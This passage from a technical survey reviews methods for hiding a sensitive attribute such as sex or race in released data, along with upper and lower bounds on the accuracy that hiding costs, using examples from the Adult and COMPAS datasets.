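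If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, equal means make their distributions identical, and Kleindessner and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, no function of Z then depends on A. Without that assumption, even linear rules can approve the groups at different rates, because removing the correlation with A equalizes only the groups' averages, while decisions use cutoffs. If both groups average zero but have standard deviations of 1 and 2, a cutoff at 2 approves 2 percent of the first and 16 percent of the second.

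Their results on Adult with ten components show how far the protection reaches:

| | Ordinary PCA | Closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured | 21.8% | 19.6% |
| Parity gap, linear classifier | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Parity gap, neural network | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Parity gap, Gaussian-kernel classifier | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The accuracies in this experiment, which reused Lee and colleagues' set-up, look implausibly high. The kernel classifier reached 93.6 percent on Adult, while Cornacchia and colleagues' best model reached 87 percent with more information. Lee and colleagues report 99.9 percent on German Credit. The target probably leaked into the features. The contrast between linear and nonlinear users still matches what the theory predicts.

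Kleindessner and colleagues also offer a variant that discards the directions in which the groups' covariances differ most. Its stricter setting cut the kernel classifier's gap to 0.09 but captured only 12.8 percent of the variance. Making the covariances exactly equal can be impossible, for instance when one group varies more in every direction. Later researchers working on linear erasure also remove the difference in means, but they look for the map that changes the data least.

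### How much variance the removal can cost

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, gave this family its first guarantee for finite samples. With enough records, their algorithm captures almost as much variance as the best fair projection and comes close to satisfying the fairness constraint. But a producer still does not know how much less variance the best fair projection captures than ordinary PCA does.

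Interlacing, a standard fact about eigenvalues, resolves this question for the closed form. The bound below follows from interlacing, but Kleindessner and colleagues do not claim it. It assumes k is smaller than the number of features.

Take the first k + 1 eigenvectors of Σ. Together they span a space of k + 1 dimensions with total variance λ₁ + … + λₖ₊₁. Requiring a direction to be perpendicular to f removes at most one dimension from that space, so it still contains k perpendicular directions that the fair projection may use. One direction of the space is left over, and the variance along it is at most λ₁, because no direction has more. The k permitted directions therefore capture at least λ₂ + … + λₖ₊₁, and the best fair projection captures at least as much as they do. Ordinary PCA captures λ₁ + … + λₖ. Subtracting gives

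variance lost by hiding ≤ λ₁ − λₖ₊₁

With eigenvalues 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, PCA captures a variance of 5 + 3 = 8, and the fair projection captures at least 3 + 1 = 4. That minimum occurs when f points along the first eigenvector. If f points along the second, the fair projection captures 5 + 1 = 6. If f points along the third or fourth, no variance is lost, because PCA already drops that direction.

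This bounds degradation as defined in the first section, with squared reconstruction error as the loss and the best k-dimensional projection as the baseline. The bound holds for any data distribution. It also does not depend on A, so a producer can compute it from the eigenvalues before knowing which attribute to hide. If the groups are Gaussian with equal covariances, the same projection is also guaranteed to hide A from every adversary.

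The bound is tight when the leading eigenvalues are similar in size and loose when one is much larger than the others. Sometimes one is much larger because the group means are far apart in that direction. If the groups are equally large and their means are 4 units apart, the difference in means contributes ¼ × 4² = 4 to the variance along f. If f is the first eigenvector in the example, 4 of its 5 units of variance come from the gap between the groups, and a method that hides A has to give up those 4 units.

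Removing more directions weakens the guarantee. Lee, Cho and colleagues remove f together with the directions in which the groups' second moments differ most. With m directions removed, the same argument shows that the fair projection captures at least λₘ₊₁ + … + λₘ₊ₖ. In the example with m = 2, this lower bound is only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 out of the original 8.

A small loss of variance also doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy. Suppose a bank's target depends only on whether a person's position along the second eigenvector is positive. If f points along that eigenvector, captured variance falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, but the bank can only guess if the other directions contain no information about the target. If f points along the first eigenvector instead, captured variance halves, but the bank loses no accuracy.

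## Upper bounds on the loss and the conditions they need, from 2017

Samadi and colleagues remarked on the missing guarantees in 2018, but two papers from 2017 had already partly supplied them. One set a limit on how far a producer may move each record. The other proved a bound on how much accuracy a certain kind of decision rule can lose. Most later bounds combine the same two elements, a measure of how far the data move and an assumption that the target does not change too abruptly as they move.

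### A hard limit on each record

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, learn a random rule that turns a person's features and label into new ones. The rule must satisfy two limits:

- Fairness: the groups' shares of each new label differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε.
- Distortion: for every combination of A, X and Y, the expected distortion of the record is at most c.

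Among the rules that satisfy both, the method picks the one whose output is closest in distribution to the original table. The producer defines distortion. On the COMPAS data, moving someone to the next age category was assigned a distortion of 1, removing a reoffence from a record 2, and adding one 10,000. Because the distortion limit applies to every kind of person, the method cannot keep the average low while badly distorting a few rare records.

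The problem is convex, so a solver finds the best rule or shows that none exists. With c = 0.25, no rule for the COMPAS data satisfied both limits when ε was about 0.2, while the unaltered data satisfied them when ε was above 0.59. A producer can therefore find out whether the two limits conflict before releasing anything, which training an encoder with weights does not show.

With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the recorded reoffending rate fell from 59.3 to 40.4 percent for African-American men and from 43.0 to 40.4 percent for white men, and did not change for women. The method lowered these rates partly by editing labels. McNamara and colleagues object that a user who cares about real outcomes has no reason to predict edited ones.

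Neither limit caps the lost accuracy. Calmon and colleagues point out that, without the distortion limit, the method could replace every record with a random draw from the whole population. The output would have exactly the original distribution, but a bank would judge each applicant on a stranger's record. The distortion limit rules this out, but the accuracy that remains depends on which changes the producer permits and what the user wants to predict. Calmon and colleagues left the effect on particular learning tasks to future work. The published version, Calmon's *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, reports a small measured loss of classification accuracy but not a bound on it.

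They do prove that the fairness and similarity of the output carry over to new people, with an error that shrinks as the table grows, but the constants are large. The COMPAS table has about 5,000 records and 144 possible combinations of group, features and label. At 95 percent confidence, the formula allows the distance between the original and altered distributions to grow by 2.06 on new data. This distance is a sum of absolute differences that can never exceed 2, so the formula gives no useful limit for this table.

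### When distortion counts changed records

A distortion limit bounds the lost accuracy if it limits how often features change. If each person's features stay the same with probability at least 1 − c, a user who keeps an old model sees its predictions change for at most a share c of people, so the error rate rises by at most c.

In *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, Farokhi (2021) proved a general version of the bound, in which the change in a model's error is at most a multiple of the total variation distance between the data before and after repair. This distance is the smallest share of records that must change to turn one distribution into the other. If the data can take only finitely many values, a linear program finds the repair that minimizes this distance.

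The bound needs no assumption about smoothness, but complete hiding makes it large. To give two groups the same distribution, a producer must change at least this share of all records:

(smaller group's share) × (total variation distance between the groups)

The distance between the groups equals the largest parity gap that any user can produce. On the Adult dataset, with sex and marital status removed, Cornacchia and colleagues' adversary implies a gap of at least 0.74. Since women are about 32 percent of the table, the producer would have to change at least 24 percent of the records. The bound would therefore allow the error rate to rise by 24 points, although always answering "no" would raise it by only about 12.

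### Smooth decision rules

McNamara and colleagues proved a bound that depends on how far records move, not on how many move. Their cleaned data have the same columns as the original, so a user can apply an old decision rule to them. Let h(x) be the probability that the rule approves a person with features x, and p(x) the probability that the person has Y = 1. The risk is the average of |h(x) − p(x)|. Suppose the rule is smooth, meaning that for any two people

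|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

where d is some measure of distance. Then

risk on f(X) ≤ risk on X + average of d(x, f(x))

The proof is short. By the triangle inequality, for each person

|h(f(x)) − p(x)| ≤ |h(f(x)) − h(x)| + |h(x) − p(x)|

Smoothness limits the first term on the right to d(x, f(x)), and averaging over everyone gives the bound. Its last term is the average reconstruction error, which a producer can estimate without knowing Y or the user's rule. The bound holds for every target and every smooth rule.

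The ten borrowers from the section on editing records show how loose the bound can be. Feldman and colleagues' repair moved every score by 5 points. A rule whose approval probability rises steadily from 0 at a score of 60 to 1 at 70 makes no mistakes on the original scores. Its steepest slope is 0.1 per point, so the bound on its risk after the repair is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the same as the risk of approving everybody. The actual risk is 0.1. A gentler rule that rises from 0 at 55 to 1 at 75 halves the added term to 0.25, but it already has a risk of 0.1 on the original scores, so its bound is 0.35.

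The most accurate rule approves people when p(x) is above a cutoff and rejects them otherwise, so its approval probability is not smooth but jumps from 0 to 1. McNamara and colleagues say their theorem does not apply to such rules, and they prove another that does.

### The cost of mistrust

Imagine one trusted party who sees X, Y and A and wants decisions that predict Y well but A badly. This party minimises

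(cost of errors about Y) − λ × (cost of errors about A)

where the second cost treats the decision as a guess at A, and λ sets the importance of fairness. McNamara and colleagues define the cost of mistrust as the rise in this quantity when the decision-maker gets only f(X).

This time they assume that the probabilities are smooth, and not the decision rule. If x and x′ are a distance d apart, P(Y = 1) may differ between them by at most l_Y × d, and P(A = 1) by at most l_A × d. These slopes l_Y and l_A are called Lipschitz constants. The theorem is

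cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ l_A) × average of d(x, f(x))

To see why, let m(x) be the amount by which approving someone is better than rejecting them. The trusted party approves people when m(x) is positive. A user who applies the same rule to f(x) decides differently only if m changes sign between x and f(x), and each such mistake increases the loss by |m(x)|. Between those two points, m can change by at most (l_Y + λ l_A) × d(x, f(x)), so if it changes sign, |m(x)| is at most that amount.

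With λ = 0, the fairness term disappears and the theorem bounds the lost accuracy of the best threshold rule. If both kinds of error count equally, the error rate rises by at most 2 × l_Y × the average distance. For example, if the probability of repayment rises by at most one percentage point per point of credit score, and hiding the attribute moves every score by 5 points, the error rate rises by at most 2 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. The true figure is probably much lower, since only people within 5 points of the cutoff can cross it. If they are a fifth of all applicants, the rise is at most 0.02.

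A producer still cannot promise this figure in advance. The slope l_Y depends on the target, which the producer may not have, and the producer cannot prove from a finite table that a probability never rises steeply between two observed values. For a target with a sharp cutoff, the slope can be very large. The producer can compute the average distance only after fitting f, and the theorem does not show how small that distance can be if f must hide A.

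Without a smoothness assumption, the loss can range from zero to the full value of the data. It is zero when f gives the same output only to people who should get the same decision, which includes every f that a user can invert.

### Experiments with the bound

McNamara and colleagues trained a neural network f to minimise the average Euclidean distance between x and f(x), minus λ times an adversary's loss in guessing A. They did not use Y in training. The attribute they hid was sex in the Adult data, and whether a person was African-American in 7,214 COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida.

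As λ increased, the largest parity gap they could produce fell, and the reconstruction error rose. The error in predicting Y rose only slightly, especially on Adult. They suggest that hiding A adds little prediction error when features uncorrelated with A predict the target. They did not estimate the Lipschitz constants, so the experiments do not test how close the bound was. Their estimate of the parity gap also relies on a single trained network, so it may have missed some leakage.

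### Why separate the producer, the user and the regulator

In McNamara and colleagues' lending example, the producer is a credit bureau, the user is a bank and the regulator is a government authority. The theorems support this division of labour by allowing the producer to give the regulator a guarantee of fairness and the user a guarantee about lost accuracy.

Because the producer handles fairness, the bank can focus on maximising accuracy. Its staff can still interpret the cleaned data because they have the original columns. McNamara and colleagues think separating these roles makes the process more transparent, even if all three parties belong to one organisation.

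The regulator can also get a guaranteed minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates, which a limit on the parity gap does not provide. Suppose the groups are the same size, and no cleaned record makes it more than 55 percent likely that a person belongs to either group. In every decision based on these records, the lower selection rate is at least 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 of the higher one. This satisfies the four-fifths rule however selective the user is.

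The arrangement loses accuracy because the bank is not trusted. A trusted bank would alter only the decisions that matter for its own target, but a producer who does not know the target must remove A from all the data.

### Optimal transport

A producer can reduce the distance that records move by using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. Movement here is measured by the average squared distance that records travel. The Wasserstein distance W between two groups is the square root of the smallest possible average. Their barycentre is the distribution between them that both groups can reach with the smallest average squared distance.

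For a single column, the optimal transport plan keeps people in order, so Feldman and colleagues' repair of two equal groups is a move to the barycentre. With several columns, the plan moves whole records. In the earlier example, two yes/no columns always agree for men and always disagree for women. Writing "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, one optimal plan pairs men at (0, 0) with women at (0, 1), and men at (1, 1) with women at (1, 0). The repaired records are (0, ½) and (1, ½). Each is as common among men as among women, so the records hide sex completely.

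This plan preserves the first column and destroys the second. Another plan with the same distortion does the reverse. A user who needs one particular column could therefore lose nothing or everything, depending on the plan.

### A bound for repaired data, and a gap in its proof

Optimal transport gives a bound that a producer can work out before repairing anything, as del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, showed in a paper whose 2019 conference version lists Gordaliza first. They compare the best classifier on the repaired data with the best one that sees both X and A. For a move to the barycentre, their theorem gives

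added error ≤ 2√2 × K × √(π₀π₁) × W

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population, and K is the steepest slope of P(Y = 1) in either group. W depends only on the original data. For the ten borrowers, the groups are 10 points apart at every rank, so √(π₀π₁) × W = ½ × 10 = 5, the distance that each score moves.

The proof has a gap, because the classifier it constructs for the repaired data still uses A. Suppose Y equals A, the groups are equally large, and X is unrelated to both. X then has the same distribution in both groups, so W = 0 and the theorem implies that the repair adds no error. But a classifier that uses A is always right, while one that uses only the repaired data is wrong half the time.

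The theorem does hold when P(Y = 1) depends only on X, because the classifier then has no use for A. Otherwise the bound needs another term. A user who averages the two groups' probabilities at each repaired record gets

added error ≤ 2K × (average distance moved) + 4π₀π₁ × (average difference between the groups' probabilities at the same repaired record)

If equally large groups differ by ten percentage points among people with the same record, the second term alone is 0.10, and moving the data less does not reduce it.

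### Partial repair by coin toss

Full repair may reduce accuracy too much, but moving everyone only part of the way to the barycentre can fail to hide the sensitive attribute at all. In an example from del Barrio and colleagues, one group's values are spread evenly between 5 and 6 and the other's between −6 and −5. After everyone has moved 90 percent of the way, the groups still do not overlap, so anyone can tell them apart.

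They instead propose random repair, which replaces each person's record with the fully repaired version with probability λ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The parity gap of any decision rule is then at most 1 − λ, or 0.10 when λ = 0.9. For any fixed rule, the error rate is λ times its error on the fully repaired data plus (1 − λ) times its error on the original data. The drawback is that two people from the same group with identical original records can end up with different records by chance.

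They tested the repairs on five numerical columns of the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained each classifier on the original data and then applied it to 2,500 repaired test records.

| Error rate | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.206 | 0.168 |
| Each column repaired separately | 0.213 | 0.215 |
| Whole records repaired | 0.208 | 0.205 |

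Repairing whole records equalised the selection rates in the test sample and caused fewer errors than repairing each column separately. Logistic regression lost almost no accuracy, but the random forest lost 3.7 points. If always answering "no" has its usual error of about 25 percent on Adult, that is nearly half the forest's advantage over doing so. Retraining on repaired data might have recovered some of the loss. The researchers did not estimate K, so the theorem can't be used to predict either result.

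### The exact price of parity in regression

When the target is a number, such as income, and the loss is squared error, the cost of demographic parity has an exact formula. It comes from Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, and from a parallel result in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020). Start with the best possible prediction for each person from X and A. Parity for a numerical prediction means that both groups have the same distribution of predictions. The cheapest way to achieve this is to move both groups' predictions to their barycentre. For two groups,

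least added squared error = π₀π₁ × W²

where W is now the distance between the groups' distributions of predictions. Slopes play no part, although the result does assume that no single prediction is shared by a sizeable part of a group.

Suppose two equal groups have predicted incomes with the same spread and means of 50 and 40 thousand dollars. Under parity they must share one mean, m. Changing a group's mean adds at least the square of the change to its squared error, so the total added is at least

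½(50 − m)² + ½(40 − m)²

This is smallest at m = 45, where it is 25, which matches the formula: 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25. Lowering every prediction in the first group by 5 and raising every prediction in the second by 5 achieves this minimum. If the squared error was 400 before, it rises to 425, so the typical error grows from 20 to about 20.6 thousand dollars.

With groups of 90 and 10 percent, the loss in accuracy would be only 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. If the predictions for two equal-sized groups followed bell curves with standard deviations of 12 and 8, the loss would be 25 + ¼ × (12 − 8)² = 29.

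In this theory, the predictor can see A. Of two people with a predicted income of 45, the one in the first group now has a prediction of 40 and the other has 50. A predictor that can't see A must give them the same prediction if their features are the same, so its loss in accuracy is at least 25 and may be much higher.

A producer who knows A and the target could release the adjusted prediction as Z. Z would hide A from every adversary, and the producer could estimate the added error beforehand. But it would be a single number, useful mainly for that target.

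In practice the producer must estimate the predictions and their distributions from data. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) analyses this step for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The added error is at most the error from aligning the groups plus an estimation error that shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records. Halving the estimation error takes eight times as many records. The paper proves that no method has a faster rate for this class of problems.

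### Ceilings on information

Another line of work measures both leakage and usefulness by mutual information. I(Z; A) is the amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero when Z hides A completely. If a producer keeps I(Z; A) at or below ε, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | A) + ε

where H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows A. The reason is that whatever Z reveals about Y either overlaps with A, which the limit caps at ε, or concerns the part of Y that A leaves open.

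On Adult, Zhao and Gordon's group sizes and base rates give an uncertainty about income of 0.804 bits, or 0.768 bits when sex is known. Hiding sex completely therefore lowers the upper limit on how useful Z can be by less than 5 percent, but an encoding that hides sex may fall far below that limit.

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, apply the same inequality to a trained model and its training data to bound the difference between the model's error on those data and its error on new people. That difference can be small even when both errors are large, so bounding it does not bound degradation.

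For a guarantee that Z keeps some usefulness, someone has to construct it. In November 2025, Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, gave a simple recipe. They require that no value of Z shift the probabilities of A by more than a small amount ε, and they also limit how much Z may reveal about X. Among the encodings that remain, they look for the one with the most information about Y. For small ε, the problem becomes approximately quadratic, and the solution comes from the largest singular value σ of a matrix built from the joint distribution of A, X and Y. When A has two values and the limit on X is loose,

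I(Z; Y) ≈ ½ ε² σ²

with Z taking two equally likely values that shift the probabilities of A in opposite directions.

The useful range is narrow in their numerical example, where X has two possible values and σ is 3.2. The theorem's condition holds only for ε below about 0.0125, and there Z keeps at most 8 percent of the information that X has about Y. The researchers plot results up to ε = 0.05, where the approximation gives Z 0.0128 nats of information about Y (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But X has only 0.0095 nats, and no encoding of X can have more. They do say that the approximation improves as ε shrinks.

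There was also little to hide in this example, since no decision based on the unaltered X could have a parity gap above 0.04. Although X gives some information about Y, it does not improve accuracy. The more likely value of Y is the same for both values of X, so a user who wants the fewest errors makes the same guess with or without the data.

The assumptions rule out most real datasets. The producer must know the exact joint distribution of A, X and Y, and every variable must have finitely many values. The method also inverts the matrix of probabilities of A given X, so X must have exactly as many possible values as A. If A is sex, recorded as male or female, then X, the whole record, can contain only one yes/no answer. The researchers expect to be able to relax this condition but leave that to future work.

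*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, a companion paper by Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund from December 2025, adds the assumption that X is related to A only through Y. Any Z computed from X, including the unaltered data, then satisfies equalized odds, so only the limit on ε has any effect. On Adult, the assumption would mean that the other columns give no clue to sex among people with the same income label. This is false because the relationship column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife".

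## Proofs that some loss cannot be avoided, from 2019

Most of the upper bounds in the previous section require an assumption about the target, such as a limit on how steeply P(Y = 1) can rise. Without such an assumption, no small bound can hold, because the target could be A itself.

### The attribute as a target

If Z hides A perfectly, every guess at A from Z has a balanced error of one half, however well the original features predicted A. With two equal groups and features that reveal A, the error rate rises from zero to 50 percent. No transformation can raise the error on a yes-or-no target by more than this, since a user can always guess the more common answer. So a bound that covers every task, including predicting A, has to allow the worst possible loss.

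For this target, better hiding means more degradation. The results of Cornacchia and colleagues' adversary imply a balanced error of about 0.13 when it guesses sex on the Adult dataset with sex and marital status removed. Perfect hiding would raise that error by at least 0.37.

The same reasoning turns McNamara and colleagues' upper bound on the rise in error into a lower bound on distortion. If f uses only X, the error rises by at most twice the slope of the target's probability times the average distance moved. Suppose the target is A, the two groups are equal in size, and the best adversary guesses A from a score with 30 percent errors. Suppose also that the probability of A changes by at most 2 percentage points per point of the score. Hiding A perfectly raises the error from 30 to 50 percent, so the scores must move by at least 0.20 / (2 × 0.02) = 5 points on average.

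Many legitimate targets are close to A, so hiding A can make them harder to predict, even if the producer only wants A itself to be unpredictable. For example, if A is sex, a hospital that plans prostate examinations needs a target that is zero for nearly all women. A useful bound must exclude such targets or allow a larger loss for them. The difference in base rates between groups is a natural measure of how close a target is to A.

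### The groups' errors cannot both be small

Zhao and Gordon proved how that difference limits accuracy. Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates, and suppose a decision rule satisfies demographic parity, so that it approves the same share p of each group. If 31 percent of men qualify and the rule approves 20 percent of them, it must refuse at least 11 percent of men who qualify. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and its approval rate. By the triangle inequality,

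|b₁ − b₀| ≤ |b₁ − p| + |p − b₀| ≤ error₁ + error₀

At least one group must have an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more. The proof does not depend on the features, the encoder or the learning algorithm, so the bound holds even with more data or a better network.

If the rule only comes close to parity, the two approval rates differ by the parity gap, and the same argument gives

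error₀ + error₁ ≥ |b₁ − b₀| − gap(Ŷ)

The gap of any decision made from Z is at most 1 − 2 BER*, so a producer can also write the bound in terms of the best adversary's error. If two groups of equal size have base rates of 90 and 10 percent for the target, perfect hiding forces an overall error rate of at least 40 percent.

The bound is tight. Zhao and Gordon point to the case Y = A, where a constant answer is always right for one group and always wrong for the other, so the two groups' error rates sum to exactly 1. The repair of ten borrowers also meets the bound.

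Zhao and Gordon describe their theorem as the first to quantify this trade-off, but it is close to Kamiran and Calders' earlier result. The overall error rate weights each group's error rate by the group's size, so it is at least the smaller group's share times the sum of the two groups' error rates. On Adult that sum must be at least 0.197, so the overall error rate must be at least 6.4 percent, the figure Kamiran and Calders had calculated. Zhao and Gordon add the groups' error rates without weights, which shows a loss that falls mainly on a small group.

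### What happened on Adult

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income, first alone and then against an adversary that predicted sex from the last hidden layer. The last column below gives the lower bound on the summed error, calculated from the parity gap in the same row.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Summed error of men and women | Parity gap | Lower bound on summed error |
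|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Because income is hard to predict, the ordinary network's summed error was already 0.275, above the theorem's lower bound of 0.197 for exact parity. The theorem therefore did not rule out reaching parity without losing accuracy, since it bounds the summed error itself rather than the increase in that error when parity is imposed.

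Changes in the bound also don't track changes in the error. Going from no adversary to an adversary weight of 5 raised the bound by 0.157 but the summed error by only 0.020. Going from 5 to 50 raised the bound by only 0.004 but the summed error by 0.065. In the second step, accuracy fell a good deal while the parity gap hardly moved, which looks more like a training problem than a loss that fairness requires.

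The loss up to a weight of 5 was small because some of the changed decisions corrected errors, as with Kamiran and Calders' classifiers. To narrow the gap by 0.157, the network had to change at least 5 percent of its decisions, but the overall error rose by only 0.9 percentage points. So at least two in five of the changes must have been corrections.

At the strongest setting, the figures imply that men's error rate rose from about 19.5 to 23.6 percent and women's from 8.0 to 12.4 percent. Always answering "no" would have given women a lower error rate, 11.3 percent. Zhao and Gordon also prove that hiding A can bring the groups' error rates closer together if the labels are nearly noiseless and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On Adult, the difference between the error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112, which they attribute to noise and differences between the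 groups' best rules.

### Accuracy against guessing the attribute

*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2020) studied the same conflict with privacy as the aim. In its example, a shopper agrees to share past purchases with an advertiser but does not want anyone to infer their age.

Their first theorem limits how well anyone can guess A. If H is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after seeing Z, every adversary's error rate is at least

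H / (2 log₂(6/H))

This lower bound is loose. When membership in two equal-sized groups is perfectly hidden, H = 1 and every adversary is wrong half the time, but the formula guarantees an error rate of only 19 percent. Nobody knows H in practice, so the researchers used the cross-entropy loss of their trained adversary instead. That loss is never smaller than H, so a weak adversary makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

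Their second result concerns accuracy. Define an adversary's advantage as 1 − 2 × its balanced error, and let D be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of Y, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. If the best adversary's advantage is at most D, then

error₀ + error₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √advantage)²

This bound is weaker than Zhao and Gordon's. For a yes-or-no target, D never exceeds the difference in base rates, so theirs is always at least as high. With Adult's base rates, D is about 0.043, so the lower bound on the summed error under perfect hiding is 0.022, compared with 0.197 from Zhao and Gordon's.

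The experiments compared nine methods, each run ten times. On Adult, the researchers predicted income and tried to hide sex, age or education. On UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 photographs of faces, they predicted sex and tried to hide age or ethnicity. No method both hid the sensitive attribute well and predicted the target accurately. Ordinary training and PCA hid the least. Adding noise to each record, as in differential privacy, either destroyed information about both the target and the sensitive attribute or left both in place. Adversarial methods gave the best trade-offs, and gradient reversal trained more reliably than two of the other methods, which lost a lot of accuracy at high weights.

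One of those rivals was MaxEnt-ARL. Balunović and colleagues' adversary later recovered sex from its encoding of the Adult dataset, so the favourable comparison with noise may be partly due to weak adversaries.

### Equalized odds has no such lower bound

A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are, so Zhao and Gordon's argument cannot rule it out. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) used this fact to look for a way of hiding A that loses less accuracy. It trains two adversaries, one on people with Y = 0 and one on people with Y = 1, so that Z hides A within each outcome.

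Write TPR, FPR and FNR for the true positive, false positive and false negative rates that both groups share under equalized odds. The groups' approval rates and error rates can then differ only because their base rates do:

parity gap = |b₁ − b₀| × |TPR − FPR|

difference in error rates = |b₁ − b₀| × |FPR − FNR|

The parity gap is therefore never larger than the perfect predictor's. The groups' error rates also match if false positives and false negatives are equally common, which is a much weaker requirement than perfect accuracy.

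The method worked best on COMPAS, where it lost the least accuracy of the methods tested. The base rates there are 40.0 percent for white defendants and 52.9 percent for Black defendants. On Adult, it was the only method that nearly eliminated the difference in error rates, which stayed around 0.12 with the others, but it made more errors overall. Zhao, Coston and colleagues attribute the extra errors to their loss function, which gives both outcomes equal weight although only a quarter of the people earn more than $50,000.

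Equalized odds can still reduce accuracy, even without a lower bound on the loss. Real features do not predict Y perfectly, so making the error rates equal can require a user to ignore useful information. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies how much usefulness is lost. Xu measures usefulness by I(Ŷ; Y), the information a prediction gives about the outcome, and unfairness by I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information it gives about the group once the outcome is known. Unfairness is zero exactly when the prediction satisfies equalized odds. The frontier is the highest usefulness available at each level of unfairness.

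Xu proves that the frontier is concave if a user may toss a coin to choose between two models and keep a record of the toss. Suppose one model has unfairness 0 and usefulness 0.10, and another has unfairness 0.04 and usefulness 0.16. Using each model half the time gives unfairness 0.02 and usefulness 0.13, so the frontier cannot fall below the straight line between them. Each further cut in unfairness along the frontier therefore reduces usefulness by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. For example, if cutting unfairness from 0.04 to 0.02 reduces usefulness by 0.03, cutting it from 0.02 to 0 reduces usefulness by at least another 0.03. Nobody knows, however, whether a trained model is on the frontier.

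Another theorem shows when some loss is certain. If X and A are independent among people with the same Y, and every outcome occurs in both groups, then the best prediction that satisfies equalized odds is the best prediction from X alone. Any user who does better by also using A must therefore violate equalized odds.

Zamani and colleagues assumed the same independence, under which the unaltered X already satisfies equalized odds. This assumption fails on the Adult dataset if the relationship column is included. As evidence for the assumption, Xu reports that a model trained on Adult without the sex column had almost no unfairness. But a model's predictions can satisfy equalized odds even when the columns it uses reveal sex. Xu does not establish when the trade-off is unavoidable for data in general.

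The measured frontiers have very different shapes. On a bank's marketing records, allowing a small amount of unfairness preserved nearly all the usefulness, but removing that last amount caused a large loss. On Adult and COMPAS, usefulness fell gradually as the permitted unfairness decreased. A producer could not have predicted either shape from the base rates.

Xu also tried a census task with 20 occupations and nine racial groups. The main version has only 2,576 records for 180 combinations of occupation and group. With so few records, the leading term of the upward bias in estimated unfairness is about 0.59 nats by Xu's formula for firm yes-or-no style decisions, and unfairness can be at most 2.2 nats. In a larger version with 576,000 records, the bias falls to 0.003 nats, so its results deserve more weight.

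### Two tasks at once

A producer who aims at equalized odds needs the target label Y, but one encoding may have to serve several targets. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that one encoding generally cannot do so if users need perfect accuracy and the producer wants to rule out every unfair use.

Suppose Z lets users predict both Y₁ and Y₂ perfectly. A malicious user could then use the prediction of Y₂ as the decision about Y₁. If the producer has ruled out unfair decisions, Y₂ must satisfy equalized odds as a prediction of Y₁, and vice versa. So among people with the same Y₁, each value of Y₂ is equally common in both groups, and the same holds with Y₁ and Y₂ swapped. These proportions determine how common each of the four combinations of Y₁ and Y₂ is, so both groups have the same mix of combinations and therefore the same base rates.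 If the base rates differ for either task, no such Z exists.

For example, let Y₁ be loan repayment, with base rates of 60 and 40 percent in the two groups, and let Y₂ be passing a driving test, which half of each group does independently of repayment. Someone could use an encoding that predicts repayment to give driving licences to those who repay loans. Among people who pass the test, 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other would then get a licence.

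The theorem excludes pairs of identical tasks, but it also needs to exclude exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default. Each outcome has different base rates in the two groups, yet an encoding that contains only the repayment outcome is enough to predict both perfectly and fairly.

Lechner and colleagues call the search for general-purpose fair representations "basically a futile effort". But their proof covers only perfect accuracy and perfect fairness against a user who may do anything with the representation Z, including award licences by credit history. Equalized odds holds on both tasks when users perfectly predict their own target. The paper leaves approximate versions, which matter most in practice, to future work.

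### Guarantees for tasks nobody has named

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, reached a more hopeful result by requiring only approximate fairness, and only on tasks that Z predicts well. They describe an encoding by α, the largest parity gap that any user can produce, and β, twice the lowest balanced error possible when predicting Y from Z.

A small α alone is not enough. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan (Y = 1), and Z equals Y for men and the opposite of Y for women. Z = 1 is equally common in both groups, so Z hides sex perfectly. But a bank that approves everyone with Z = 1 approves every man who would repay and no woman who would. Z is also useless for predicting repayment, since it is 1 for half the people who repay and half of those who don't.

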